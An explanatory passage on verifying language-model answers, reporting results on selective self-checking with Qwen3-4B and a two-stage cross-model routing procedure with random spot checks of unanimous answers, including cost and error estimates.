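Checking only the answers that seem likely to be wrong also saves calls, and it limits the harm from checks that change correct answers to wrong ones. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured both effects with Qwen3-4B. The model tested its own answer in at least two ways, for example by substituting it back into the problem, and was told to change it only if a test failed. A small classifier, trained on problems with known answers, decided which answers to check.

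| Questions | Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | No check | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Competition mathematics | Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Check doubtful answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |
| School mathematics | No check | 93.4% | 1,180 | – |
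| School mathematics | Check every answer | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.3% |
| School mathematics | Check doubtful answers | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| School mathematics | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | – |
| Common sense | No check | 76.5% | 2,234 | – |
| Common sense | Check every answer | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |

The last column gives a share of all questions. On the common-sense questions, checking changed 5.9% of the answers from right to wrong and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so it can have corrected only about 1.8%, less than a third as many as it made wrong.

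The large gain on competition mathematics came mainly from finishing incomplete attempts. The first attempt had reached its length limit in 45.4% of cases. Of the attempts that finished normally, 98.2% were already correct, and checking all of them lowered this to 97.8%. Raising the limit therefore worked about as well as checking and used fewer tokens. Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding a check.

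A user can avoid harmful changes by keeping the original answer and treating a different one as a warning. The warning may be false, but the correct answer isn't lost.

### A two-stage procedure

Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, combined resampling with a second model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 1,001 multiple-choice questions about videos three times each. Its answers differed on 207 questions, and for those Saluru used an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for Gemini's best single run to 68.4%, a gain of 14 questions.

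About 316 answers were still wrong. Even if Claude had been wrong on all 207 questions it received, at least 109 of the remaining errors would be on the 794 questions where Gemini gave the same answer three times. The procedure accepts these self-consistent errors without a second opinion, and nothing in its output reveals how many there are. Sending a random share of the unanimous answers to the second model fills this gap:

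1. Ask the solver each question three times in separate sessions, at a temperature above zero if possible, and keep the first answer as the one to check.
2. Send every question on which the three answers differ to a model from another family.
3. Choose 10% of the unanimous questions at random and send those too.
4. Have the second model answer each question without seeing the solver's answer.
5. Settle the differences between the two models with a calculation, a test or a reliable source.

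In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Suppose the solver's samples differ on 250 questions, where 110 of its first answers are wrong, and agree on the other 750, where 90 are wrong. The solver uses 3,000 calls. The second model uses 250 for the disagreements and 75 for the random share, for a total of 3,325 calls.

The 75 random questions will contain about nine wrong answers. If the second model repeats a third of them, the comparison exposes the other six, along with some false alarms that the user has to rule out. Six in 75 is 8%, which suggests about 60 errors among the 750 unanimous answers. The true number is 90. The estimate is too low because the comparison misses errors that both models make, so it is best read as a minimum. It is also imprecise, since six errors in a sample this small are compatible with a rate from about 4% to 16%.

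The random share therefore catches few errors, but the user can use it to judge how far to trust unanimous answers. The sample has to be random because questions that look difficult would not represent the rest. It also has to be large enough to include some errors. If 8% of answers contain visible errors, a sample of 20 has a 19% chance of containing none, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 75.

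The random share is still needed when the options of multiple-choice questions are shuffled. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), language models answered each question with the options in eight different orders. When a model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer was still wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases.

The two-stage procedure saves money only if a call to the second model costs more than about three times as much as a call to the solver. The alternative, asking each model every question once, takes only 2,000 calls and also exposes self-consistent errors that the second model doesn't share. If a call to the second model costs r times as much as a call to the solver, the two-stage procedure costs 3,000 + 325r and the alternative costs 1,000 + 1,000r, in units of one solver call. At r = 10, the costs are 6,250 and 11,000.

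Sending fewer questions to the second model also loses some of the benefit. Xue and colleagues sent only moderately uncertain answers to a second model, and they had to send 40% to 49% of the questions to keep 70% of the improvement. If the random share contains more errors than the user can accept, the remaining 675 unanimous questions should go to the second model as well.
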